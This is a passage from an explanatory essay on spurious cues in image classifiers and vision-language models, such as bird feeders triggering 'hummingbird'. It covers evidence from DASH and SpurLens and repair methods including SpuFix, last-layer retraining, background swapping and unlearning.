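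The third control is to try random positions. The Fisher vector classifier divides the picture into areas and describes each area separately, so it may respond to the tag only in the bottom left corner. A tag that works only there is still a harmful feature, but a narrow one. A cue should therefore be tested first in its usual position, because random positions alone could miss the effect, and then in random ones, to avoid exaggerating how general the effect is. The cue's size should vary as well, since it made such a large difference in *Corner Cases*.

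Finally, the tester should show the same edited pictures to several classifiers, including some that played no part in choosing or making them. If only one changes its prediction, the cue may be specific to that network, as the horse tag appears to have been. If most do, the training photographs are the more likely source. Agreement isn't proof, because the classifiers may all be reacting to the same pasting artefact, so each should also be tested with the neutral patch. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses guided image generation to look for pictures on which classifiers disagree as much as possible, which can reveal a cue that one classifier has learned and another has not.

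## Whether the errors come only from having to name a class

An ImageNet classifier cannot be right about a photograph of an empty bird feeder, because it has to answer with one of a thousand names and "bird feeder" isn't among them. One could therefore object that such errors reveal a gap in the list of names rather than a fault in the classifier. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

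1. The classifier must return one of its classes, even for a photograph that shows none of them.
2. A photograph of an empty feeder shows none of them, so every possible answer is wrong.
3. "Hummingbird" is the nearest wrong answer, and a person who had to pick a name from the list would choose it too.
4. The error therefore comes from the list and not from what the classifier has learned.

The classifier's high confidence doesn't refute this argument. If every photograph showed one of the thousand classes, a feeder would make "hummingbird" almost certain, as it does in the training photographs.

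The third premise is the weak point. "Hummingbird" is the nearest answer only if a feeder counts as evidence for hummingbirds, and the classifier had to learn that. A feeder looks more like a bottle, and "pop bottle" is also an ImageNet class. Any answer is wrong because the list has no class for feeders, but that doesn't explain why the classifier picks a bird. The objection could still be right about how serious the problem is. If the errors disappeared whenever a correct answer was available, the learned link between feeders and hummingbirds would do little damage, and adding the missing classes would fix the errors.

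### Photographs with a correct class available

The second premise is false for some photographs. For bees on a feeder or a grasshopper among leaves, "bee" or "grasshopper" would be correct, but the classifiers that Neuhaus and colleagues tested labeled these photographs "hummingbird" and "koala". A defender of the objection could reply that the feeder is more prominent than the bees. The classifier would then be labeling the feeder, for which it has no correct class.

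This reply doesn't work for the fountains that classifiers label "fireboat" because of their water jets, since the fountain is the subject of the photograph and "fountain" is on the list. It also has difficulty explaining insertion tests, where the original object's class is always available. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the classifier answered "insect" for 52% of the other objects placed on the most effective insect background.

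These cases show that a cue can lead a classifier to choose a wrong class even when a correct one is available. They are selected examples, though, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary photographs.

### Classifiers with a class for the cue

Because ImageNet-21k has classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, a network trained on it can label a bird feeder as "bird feeder". Neuhaus and colleagues measured the mean spurious AUC of several such networks before and after fine-tuning, a second round of training that replaces ImageNet-21k's classes with the thousand in ImageNet-1k. The table compares these networks with others of the same design trained only on ImageNet-1k.

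| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned | ImageNet-21k, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.939 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.846 | 0.892 | 0.919 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |

Across the five networks, between 54% and 83% of the benefit of training on ImageNet-21k remains after fine-tuning removes the extra class names. With the long list, ViT-B scores 0.081 higher than the version trained only on ImageNet-1k, and after fine-tuning it still scores 0.067 higher. Two networks with the same thousand names can therefore depend on cues to very different degrees, so what they have learned must matter, not only the list.

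ImageNet-21k also has about eleven times as many photographs as ImageNet-1k, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data rather than the extra class names. The AUC also doesn't measure how often the classifier's answer changes. A more direct test would count how often a network labels flags without poles as "flagpole", with and without "flag" among its classes.

Even if "hummingbird" is the best available class for an empty feeder, a classifier that has learned to recognise the bird should give that class a higher score when a bird is present. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore argue that a perfect AUC should be easy to reach. Having to choose a class can explain why the classifier labels an empty feeder "hummingbird", but it is a poor explanation for the feeder scoring higher than a real hummingbird.

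Giving the spurious feature its own class doesn't always solve the problem. ImageNet-21k has both "flag" and "flagpole" classes, and the ViT-B trained on it separates flags from flagpoles much better than the versions with a thousand classes do. But its AUC for "flagpole" is still low. This may be partly because a photograph of a flag on its pole could reasonably be given either label, which would blur the difference between the two classes during training.

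Two other networks, Swin-B and Swin-L, scored only 0.808 and 0.820 with the long list, and improved to 0.877 and 0.898 after fine-tuning. Neuhaus and colleagues describe the Swin networks as losing some of their score during fine-tuning, but their results show the opposite. The initial scores may be low because a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder has several correct names in ImageNet-21k. If a network divides its probability among them, "hummingbird" scores lower even though the bird is there. It is unclear why this would affect the Swin networks more than the others.

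### Models that can answer "no"

If the errors come only from having to name a class, a model that can report that there is no hummingbird should not report one because of an empty feeder. Two classifiers described earlier could report that any given kind of object was absent. The tennis racket classifier almost never reported a racket because of a person, but the Fisher vector classifier reported a horse in a picture of a car with a copyright tag.

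Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, allow a much larger test. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for photographs in which an object is absent but a model answers "yes" to the question "Can you see a [name of the object] in this image?" They tested 380 objects, including the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. Their automated search has four stages:

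1. **Queries.** A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object, without mentioning the object or its parts. For a hummingbird, one might be a garden full of red flowers. A second version of the search turns each description into a picture and adjusts the picture to mislead the model being tested.
2. **First retrieval.** For each query, the program fetches the 20 most similar images from ReLAION-5B, a collection of images from the web. It discards any in which an object detector finds the object with a confidence above 0.1, and keeps the rest only if the model answers "yes".
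3. **Second retrieval.** For each image it has kept, the program fetches 50 similar images, leaving out near-duplicates, and applies the same two checks. This shows whether the error is isolated or affects a whole type of picture.
4. **Clustering.** The program groups the remaining images by similarity.

In the second version, the program adjusts the image generator's inputs $C$ to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{vlm}}(\text{yes} \mid q(C)) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object} \mid q(C))\big)$$

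where $q(C)$ is the generated picture, $p_{\text{vlm}}$ is the model's probability of answering "yes", and $p_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's confidence that the object is present. The first term alone would reward the program for drawing a hummingbird. The second term penalises that, so the program has to find something else that makes the model answer "yes".

The search found over 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. These totals combine both versions of the search for three models, PaliGemma and two variants of LLaVA-NeXT, so they may count some images more than once. The program keeps only the images on which a model fails, so the totals don't measure how often the models fail. But the clusters show that a model can make this kind of error across many similar images even when it can answer "no".

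Some clusters involve cues like those that mislead ImageNet classifiers. PaliGemma reported a fireboat in pictures of water cannon, and a LLaVA-NeXT model reported a fountain pen in pictures of handwriting. Other clusters probably have different causes. PaliGemma also reported a puck in pictures of stacked oranges. Oranges and pucks rarely appear together, so the round shape is a more likely explanation. The search also found more errors for rare objects than for common ones. A model that has learned little about what a ptarmigan looks like may answer "yes" when shown a mountainside because it associates the name with mountains. Therefore, not all of the 19,000 clusters reflect harmful spurious features.

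### Transfer to other models

Augustin and colleagues then showed the images to models that had played no part in finding them. Prismatic, which uses CLIP to process images, wrongly answered "yes" to 60% of them on average, compared with 18% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 11% for Llama 3.2-VL. Prismatic and Qwen2-VL-72B recognised objects that were present about equally often, in 83% and 85% of photographs, so a greater general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain the difference between them. A Qwen2-VL with a much smaller language model had a rate of 19%, so the size of the language model made little difference.

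The researchers also built a benchmark, DASH-B, from images that misled Qwen2-VL-72B, Llama 3.2-VL and at least one of the original three models. Two people checked that the object was absent from these images. The benchmark covers 70 objects and contains 1,341 of these images, along with a similar number of photographs that do show the object.

| Model | Correct "yes" (object present) | Correct "no" (object absent) |
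|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-2-3B | 96.8% | 40.9% |
| Ovis2-8B | 98.0% | 44.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 97.8% | 50.3% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 97.8% | 57.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 90.1% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 77.0% |

On POPE, an older benchmark of COCO photographs, PaliGemma-2-3B, Ovis2-8B and LLaVA-OneVision correctly answered "no" at least 94.9% of the time. They scored much lower on DASH-B, partly because its photographs, like those in Spurious ImageNet, were selected for having misled other models. DASH-B therefore overstates how often the models would fail on randomly chosen photographs. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so models from 2026 may score differently.

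### Detector errors and the wording of the question

Some of the apparent errors could be correct answers about objects that the detector missed. To check this, Augustin and colleagues looked at ten of PaliGemma's images for each of the 380 objects. The object was present in 5.2% of the images, and another 7.8% were unclear. The detector missed tiny mountain bikes and plush mice, for example, and didn't count vans as cars. Excluding both groups of images leaves 87% of the sample, so detector errors can't explain most of the result.

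The wording of the question is a more serious problem for PaliGemma. Augustin and colleagues asked about the same images in eleven ways. PaliGemma answered "yes" for more than 85% of them when asked "Can a … be seen in the image?", but for only about 31% when asked "Is … in the image?", which resembles a question from its training. The two LLaVA-NeXT models varied much less, averaging about 80% across all the wordings. PaliGemma could reject many of these objects when the question was familiar, so its errors don't come from the picture alone.

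A yes-or-no question also suggests the object by naming it, and some models may tend to agree. *SpurLens* reports that Qwen2-VL answered that the object was present in 5% to 7% of cases when the image was completely black. Because no cue was visible, these errors must come from the question or from the model's general habits. Measuring the cue's effect therefore requires comparing the model's answers to the same questions with and without the cue.

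### The two gaps in *SpurLens*

*SpurLens* makes this comparison with essentially the same two gaps that Plumb and colleagues used for tennis rackets. The recognition gap is how much more often a model outputs "yes" with the cue than without it, in images that contain the object. The false-report gap is the same difference in images that don't contain the object.

If a model answers "yes" too often regardless of the picture, both rates in a gap rise by similar amounts, so subtracting one from the other largely removes the bias.

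An object detector ranks the photographs by its confidence that a proposed cue is present. The program asks the model a question in three wordings and compares its answers on the 50 or 100 highest-ranked photographs with those on the same number of lowest-ranked ones. It does this for every proposed cue and, for each object, keeps the cue with the largest gap between the two sets of answers.

On COCO photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects with the cue present and 67.6% without it. Having to name a class can't be the cause of this drop, because the model only had to say "yes" when the object was there. But as with the tennis rackets, objects in unusual surroundings may also be smaller or harder to see, which could explain part of the drop.

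The false reports provide a more direct test of the objection. The next table shows how often each model reported an absent object.

| Model | ImageNet, with cue | ImageNet, without | COCO, with cue | COCO, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.8% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 9.0% | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 18.4% | 1.0% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
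| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

GPT-4o-mini reported an absent object 26 times as often with the cue as without it on the ImageNet classes, and 8 times as often on COCO. The 26-fold ratio is so large because the rate without the cue is very low. Even with the cue, the model made the error in only about one in twenty photographs. If photographs with and without the cue don't differ in other relevant ways, Tian and Pearl's formula gives a probability of sufficiency of about 5% on ImageNet and 10% on COCO. The cues are therefore harmful, but they usually don't produce the error.

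Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from February 2026, is the only one of the five from that year. It made more false reports than the older Qwen2-VL on ImageNet but fewer on COCO. *SpurLens* cautions against using its results to rank models, partly because the strongest cue it finds can differ between models. The results for Qwen3.5-9B show that the problem still existed in at least one 2026 model, but not how common it is in larger ones.

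### How reliable the gaps are

Choosing the cue with the largest gap can make the gaps look bigger than they are. Suppose a model reports an absent object in 2% of photographs, whatever else they show. Two groups of 50 photographs would then average one false report each. But if a tester tries 30 cues and each comparison is independent, there is about a two in three chance that, for at least one cue, the first group will have at least three more false reports than the second, a gap of at least six percentage points from luck alone. *SpurLens* compares its gaps with a random baseline and finds the signals statistically significant, so luck doesn't explain all of them. Measuring the chosen cues again on new photographs would show how much luck adds to the gaps.

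Missing labels may also exaggerate the false-report gap. If nobody labelled a fire hydrant at the edge of a street scene, a model that correctly reports it will be marked wrong. Unlabelled hydrants are more likely on a street than in a kitchen, so they raise the false-report rate mainly for photographs with the cue. *SpurLens* leaves out three COCO objects that often lack labels, including keyboards, but labels may be missing for other objects too.

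Augustin and colleagues re-examined 137 cases in which PaliGemma had apparently reported an absent object in COCO photographs, and found that the object was present in 25.5% of them. If a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's apparent false reports on COCO photographs with the cue were also correct, its false-report rate on those photographs would fall from 11.2% to 8.4%, which is still six times the rate without the cue.

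The detector is a smaller concern, because *SpurLens* uses it to find the cue, not to decide whether the object is absent. People agreed with the detector about the cue in 93% of the COCO photographs they checked and 89% of the ImageNet ones. Most disagreements were over photographs where the detector had reported the cue. If the cue was missing from some of those, the measured gaps would probably be too small.

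*SpurLens* also ran a test close to the better version of the token-removal test suggested earlier. It dropped every image token that showed the object, then asked whether the object was there. For COCO, Qwen2-VL's answer was "yes" for 35.3% of the altered photographs with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The missing tokens may have revealed the object's outline, which could explain why both rates are much higher than for ordinary photographs. But tokens were removed in the same way from both groups, so the outline doesn't easily explain why the cue more than doubled the rate.

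### What remains of the objection

Having to name a class probably makes the errors more frequent. When vision-language models could answer "no", even the strongest cue for each object led them to falsely report the object in only 5% to 22% of photographs on average. The robust ResNet50, which had to name a class, made 21 errors on the 30 unfiltered photographs of feeders, canals without gondolas, and flags. But the models, cues and photographs all differ, and the robust ResNet50 is a weak classifier, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from having to name a class.

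If a classifier has no correct class for an empty feeder and labels it "hummingbird", the error doesn't show that the classifier would choose "hummingbird" over a correct answer. A tester can avoid this problem by using cue-only images that clearly show an object from another of the classifier's classes, such as a large bee next to a feeder.

Having to name a class does not fully explain the errors, even for the feeder. *SpurLens* searched for cues that make LLaVA report a bird in photographs without one, and the strongest cue it found was a feeder, although LLaVA could have answered "no".

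## Removing a classifier's dependence on a known cue

Neuhaus and colleagues propose SpuFix, which corrects a classifier's output without changing the trained network. If bird feeders make the classifier predict "hummingbird", SpuFix subtracts the feeder's contribution from the "hummingbird" logit. Researchers could instead find the training photographs with feeders, discard them or give them less weight, and retrain the classifier, but Neuhaus and colleagues consider this infeasible for ImageNet because someone would have to relabel the images in every class that has a spurious feature.

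### Subtracting the cue's points

A class's logit is a constant plus the contributions $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ of its neural PCA components. SpuFix takes the components that people have marked as spurious and removes their contributions wherever these are positive:

$$\text{corrected logit} = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in M_k} \max\big(0,\ \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)\big)$$

Here $M_k$ lists the components marked as spurious for class $k$. Negative contributions stay because, according to Neuhaus and colleagues, they have a different meaning.

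For example, the "hummingbird" logit of the invented classifier from earlier starts at −2 and gains 8 points for a bird and 8 for a feeder. If 15% of the class's training photographs show a feeder, feeders add 1.2 points on average. Neural PCA measures contributions relative to this average, so $\alpha$ is 6.8 for a photograph with a feeder and −1.2 for one without.

| Photograph | Best rival | Logit before | Feeder component $\alpha$ | Logit after |
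|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird and feeder | 4 | 14 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Hummingbird only | 4 | 6 | −1.2 | 6 |
| Feeder only | 4 | 6 | 6.8 | −0.8 |
| Neither | 4 | −2 | −1.2 | −2 |

The empty feeder now scores below the rival class, while the hummingbird at a feeder still scores above it. However, the classifier can no longer use feeders to recognise birds that are hard to see. If a blurred bird adds only 4 points, a photograph of it at a feeder scores 10 before the correction and 3.2 after it, below the rival's 4.

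SpuFix also works less well for common cues. A feeder still adds 1.2 points compared with no feeder, and this remainder grows with the share of training photographs that show one. If 90% of the photographs showed a feeder, its average contribution would be 7.2 points and SpuFix would subtract only 0.8. A photograph of an empty feeder would then score 5.2, and the classifier would still label it "hummingbird".

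### Transferring the correction to other networks

Neuhaus and colleagues found the spurious components in a robust ResNet50, and another network has different neurons. To find the feeder in the other network, they run the hummingbird training photographs through both and look for the direction $b$ that varies most closely with the feeder component:

$$b = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\|b\|_2 = 1} \sum_{s \in I_k} \big\langle b,\ \tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k \big\rangle\, \alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s)$$

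Symbols with a tilde refer to the other network. $\tilde\psi_k(x_s)$ lists the points that each of that network's neurons adds to the class's score for photograph $x_s$, and a bar denotes the average over the class. The sum is proportional to the covariance between the position along $b$ and the feeder's contribution in the robust network.

The solution can be calculated directly by multiplying each photograph's deviation from the average by its $\alpha$, adding up the results and scaling the total to length 1. In the invented example, where $\alpha$ takes only two values, this gives the direction from the average photograph without a feeder to the average photograph with one. A class with several spurious components has several such directions. These may overlap, so a least-squares calculation divides the points among them before SpuFix subtracts anything.

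This matching requires no new labels, but it can capture more than the cue. If hummingbirds at feeders are also sharper and closer to the camera, the direction will include some of that difference, and SpuFix will remove part of the class score that comes from the bird itself.

### Results of SpuFix

The correction raised the robust ResNet50's mean spurious AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The AUC rose for 95 of the 100 classes, and by at least 0.1 for 49 of them. For "flagpole" it rose from 0.279 to 0.819. Neuhaus and colleagues regard the drop in accuracy as a good sign, because several of the new errors are on photographs where the usual cropping has cut out the object, such as a puck.

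Other networks gained much less:

| Classifier | Additional training data | AUC before | AUC after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | None | 0.630 | 0.763 | −0.6 points |
| ResNet101 | None | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 0.803 | 0.819 | 0 |
| VOLO-D5 | None | 0.882 | 0.907 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 0.917 | 0.925 | −0.1 points |
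| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k | 0.921 | 0.927 | 0 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | JFT-300M | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0 |

Having less room to improve can't fully explain the best networks' smaller gains. ConvNeXt-L without additional data started at only 0.803 and gained 0.016, whereas pretraining on ImageNet-21k took the same design to 0.910. The matching probably captures only part of what these networks have learned about each cue. Still, the correction has almost no downside, and Neuhaus and colleagues recommend it for any ImageNet classifier.

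These AUCs may overstate how well the method works, because Neuhaus and colleagues used $\alpha$ both to choose the test photographs and to decide what to subtract. So they repeated the test on the 30 photographs of feeders, canals and flags that they had collected without using $\alpha$ or any classifier.

| Class (10 photographs each) | Errors before | Errors after | Mean probability before | Mean probability after |
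|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Gondola | 8 | 4 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole | 7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The errors fell from 21 to 7, so the benefit does not depend on how the researchers chose the photographs. The check covers only three cues and only the robust network, which gained the most from SpuFix. It also counts an error only when the classifier predicts the class associated with the cue, so the corrected classifier will still mislabel an empty feeder as something else.

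### What a successful removal proves

If a classifier stops labeling a photograph of an empty feeder "hummingbird" when SpuFix removes the feeder component, that component was necessary for the label. If the correction caused no new errors among the 30 photographs, the spurious components were necessary for 14 of the 21 original errors. Unlike insertion tests, SpuFix changes no pixels, so it leaves no edges, holes or shadows that might affect the classifier.

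Subtracting enough points from any logit will change the classifier's answer, whether or not the points came from the feeder, so a changed answer alone does not show that SpuFix removed the feeder's influence. The AUC is a better test because subtracting the same number of points from every photograph's "hummingbird" logit would lower all the "hummingbird" probabilities but leave their order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The AUC rose because SpuFix took more points from the cue-only images than from the photographs of real class objects.

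However, removing the feeder component can't show whether the feeder or red flowers produced the answer, because the component responds to both. If the removal doesn't change the answer, the feeder may still have contributed to it through components that nobody marked as spurious.

### Retraining the last layer

A second approach keeps the network's internal features but learns new weights for them. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the usual way, then fit a new final layer on a small set of photographs in which the cue is not correlated with the class. They call this deep feature reweighting.

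Removing a classifier's dependence on a cue can work only if the classifier has also learned the object. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training birds have a matching background. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network classifies least accurately. An ordinary ResNet50 scored 73.8% on the original images and 93.7% on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. Even a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% on the original images and 94% against grey. These networks, which had already trained on ImageNet, could recognise the birds well, but background features outweighed bird features in their predictions.

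The same team also found that the logit for a Waterbirds image is roughly the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. This supports the simple addition used in the invented classifier, at least for images made by pasting one thing onto another.

Retraining the last layer takes only minutes on a single graphics processor, even for a large ImageNet network. Assembling the small set of photographs for retraining is harder. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that the set has to be balanced across the combinations of class and cue, so someone must know the cue and find photographs that break the usual pairing.

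The tests on grey backgrounds show the object without the cue. The mismatched photographs in Waterbirds come closer to testing for harm, because a land bird on water shows the waterbird's cue without a waterbird, just as a bee on a feeder shows the hummingbird's cue without a hummingbird. But the land bird also lacks its usual land background, so an error may come from the presence of water or the absence of land. Photographs of water without a bird would test the cue by itself, but Waterbirds has none.

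### Sorting photographs by the strength of the cue

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, offer a way to find suitable photographs in the data one already has. They start from the neurons that people had labelled as spurious for each ImageNet class and score every photograph $x$ in class $c$:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

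Here $\mathcal{S}(c)$ is the set of spurious neurons for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that output within the class. A score of 2 means the cues are, on average, two standard deviations stronger than usual for that class. For "otter", the high-scoring photographs show plenty of water and the low-scoring ones show otters on land.

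The spurious gap is accuracy on high-scoring photographs minus accuracy on low-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues tested 89 models and found that all did worse overall on the low-scoring photographs, and that the same classes tended to have large gaps in different models. Some classes had a negative gap because the cue was more strongly associated with another class. One would expect this when two classes share a spurious feature, such as the water jets of fountains and fireboats.

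To close the gaps, they continue training the final layer on the low-scoring photographs, and they report that this reduces accuracy only slightly. People have to label the neurons first, and collecting the 5,000 labels for ImageNet required a large study. For a new task, one can reuse the features of an existing robust network and fit a new final layer in minutes, but someone still has to judge which neurons are spurious.

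The spurious gap compares photographs that all show the class object, so it doesn't measure how the classifier responds to cue-only images. This kind of retraining also may not improve that response. If no photograph in the retraining set contains a feeder, a neuron that responds only to feeders outputs nothing, so training doesn't change its weight. The classifier may close the gap by learning to give the bird a higher score, but still score an empty feeder as highly for "hummingbird" as before.

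Real neurons respond to mixtures of things, and many training programs gradually shrink unused weights, so the outcome may be less stark. But the retraining set should include feeders in photographs of other classes to reliably lower the feeder's weight. The balanced set for Waterbirds includes the equivalent, land birds on water.

### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Where no photograph breaks the usual pairing, one can make some. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, describe a method called AutoBackSwap with the following steps:

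1. A person marks the object in a few hundred photographs, using a coarse grid of 16 by 16 squares.
2. A small network learns from these marks to separate object from background in all the training photographs.
3. An inpainting program fills the hole that each object leaves in its background.
4. During training, the program pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicts the class.

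They compared it with other methods on Waterbirds, once with the full training set and once without the 240 photographs that show a bird on the wrong background. The figures are worst-group accuracies for a ResNet50.

| Method | With mismatched photographs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

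Last-layer retraining worked well with the mismatched photographs, but without them it did worse than ordinary training. AutoBackSwap did almost as well without them. One person took a little over four hours to mark the birds in the 287 photographs it used for Waterbirds. The quality of the inpainting mattered little, since filling the holes with the photograph's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Marking too little of the bird lowered accuracy much more, probably because pieces of the bird then remained in the background.

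Roder and Schweighofer tested the classifiers on objects with unfamiliar backgrounds, but not on backgrounds without an object. The method might still reduce harm, because swapping would put some bees in front of feeders, which could lower the weight the classifier gives to the feeder. But every training image contains an object. Roder and Schweighofer's comparison also included an older method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, which trains on backgrounds with the object removed and lowers the probability of the class on them. It reached 79.1% without the mismatched photographs.

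AutoBackSwap replaces only the background. It would treat a feeder beside the bird as background and replace it, but it can't remove a cue that is part of the object or overlaps it.

### Unlearning in vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures can be trained directly on images that show the cue without the object, because "no" is a correct answer when the question is whether the object is present. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents PURGE, a method that does this through unlearning, which is further training that makes a model less likely to give particular answers.

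In one version of PURGE, a language model proposes cues for each object and a detector finds them in photographs. Photographs with the object but without the cue form the "retain" set, and photographs with the cue but without the object form the "forget" set. The simplest training objective is to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \log P(\text{yes}) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \log P(\text{yes})$$

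where $P(\text{yes})$ is the probability that the model reports the object and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the forgetting. The second term has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing the probability down and damage the model. The preferred objective, negative preference optimisation, compares the probability with that of the original model, and the push fades once it has fallen far enough.

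A second version makes its forget set by masking out the object. It also adds other photographs without the object, where the correct answer is "no". A third collects the model's own mistakes. The table shows how often a model reported an absent object before and after training with each version.

| Test images | Before | Cue-only photographs | Masked objects | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
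| Photographs with the object masked out | 61.2% | 21.4% | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| Photographs with the object inpainted away | 64.8% | 22.5% | 15.8% | 19.2% |
| Unedited cue-only photographs | 56.0% | 19.8% | 14.9% | 17.3% |

On images that contained the cue but not the object, false reports of the object fell by about two thirds or more in every case. The version trained with masked objects may have done best because its training also included examples where the correct answer was "no". It could have learned to treat a masked region as a sign that the answer is "no", but that can't explain the whole result, because it improved almost as much on unedited photographs.

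After unlearning, LLaVA-1.6-7B gave more correct "yes" answers on the POPE benchmark, so it did not reduce false reports by answering "no" to everything. Fewer than 1% of its answers on three benchmarks changed from right to wrong. However, the training data and POPE both use COCO photographs and similar yes-or-no questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. The paper also gives two accuracies, 71.9% and 78.3%, for what appears to be the same model on the same benchmark, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

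Each version used about 16,000 training examples, repeated five times, on a server with two H100 processors. This takes far less compute than training such a model from scratch, but much more than SpuFix.

### Unknown cues and side effects

Most of these methods need a person or a program to identify the cue first. SpuFix can subtract only the components that people marked, and last-layer retraining needs photographs sorted by cue. AutoBackSwap works without identifying which part of the background matters, but it assumes that the cue is in the background. PURGE can propose cues automatically, but it will miss any that its language model doesn't list or its detector can't find.

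Removing one cue can also make a classifier rely more on another. Li and colleagues, who created the watermark test ImageNet-W, reported this effect, and *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey about language models, lists the interaction between shortcuts as an open problem. Training changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error. If removing the feeder lowers the probability of the correct answer from 99% to 70%, the error rises from 1% to 30%, and the updates to the weights on every other helpful feature, including red flowers, become 30 times as large.

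In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which training edits, such as replaced backgrounds or watermarks, cover only some of the cues. In this model, covering more cues never lowers the worst-group accuracy, but it can lower the accuracy of individual groups. Deep networks showed the same pattern on synthetic and real images. A tester who checks only the worst group, or only the cue that the edits removed, could therefore miss new errors elsewhere.

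Alavi also considers using one program to propose edits and a second, the validator, to approve those that leave the correct label unchanged. If the validator wrongly approves an edit that alters the object, training teaches the classifier to ignore the object. In the linear model with noise-free data, one such mistake can make the classifier ignore the core feature entirely.

SpuFix doesn't retrain any weights, so it can't strengthen other cues in this way. But it can still change a photograph's label to another class that shares the cue. One of the classifiers that MaungMaung and colleagues tested already labelled some of the "hummingbird" cue-only images "sulphur butterfly", and lowering the "hummingbird" logit would make that label more common.

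## What the distinction means for trusting a classifier

Repairs only help with cues that someone has found, and a classifier's test accuracy may give no hint of the others. Accuracy is an average over the groups of photographs in the test set, weighted by their size:

$$A = \sum_g q_g\, a_g$$

Here $q_g$ is the share of test photographs in group $g$, and $a_g$ is the accuracy on that group. Suppose five of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs show a feeder with a bee or some other object but no hummingbird. A classifier that gets all five wrong scores only 0.01 percentage points lower than one that gets them all right. At 80% accuracy, the standard error from randomly sampling 50,000 photographs is about 0.18 points, so nobody would notice the difference. A larger test set won't help if people collect it in the same way, because the share of these photographs stays the same.

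Neuhaus and colleagues expect that people will probably notice a spurious class extension only after deployment. Even a spurious shared feature, which does lower accuracy for a class such as "fountain", may hardly affect average accuracy over a thousand classes.

### Empty feeders in use

Suppose a biologist runs a classifier on 100,000 photographs. It correctly labels 90 of the 100 that show a hummingbird, but it also applies the "hummingbird" label to 700 of the 1,000 that show a feeder without one. Even if it never makes this mistake on the other 98,900 photographs, only about 11% of its "hummingbird" labels (90 of 790) are correct, although its score on the ImageNet test set hasn't changed.

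The result depends heavily on how many empty feeders there are and how often they mislead the classifier:

| Photographs with only a feeder | Share called "hummingbird" | False alarms | "Hummingbird" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 7 | 93% |
| 100 | 70% | 70 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 64% |

Measuring accuracy on the biologist's own photographs wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem either. In 100,000 photographs, the classifier makes 710 errors about whether a hummingbird is present, so its accuracy is 99.3%. A program that never answered "hummingbird" would score 99.9%. The biologist needs to know what share of the "hummingbird" answers are correct, which requires checking a sample of them.

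A different problem arises if the classifier needs the feeder to recognise some of the birds. Suppose that, of the 100 hummingbirds, the classifier found all 50 at feeders but only 40 of the 50 elsewhere. In a forest without feeders, it would produce no false alarms from feeders but miss about 20% of the hummingbirds. A biologist can check the flagged photographs and delete the false alarms, but would have to search the rejected photographs to find the missed birds. In medicine, a false alarm may lead to unnecessary surgery, and a miss may leave a dangerous condition untreated.

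### Surgical ink on harmless moles

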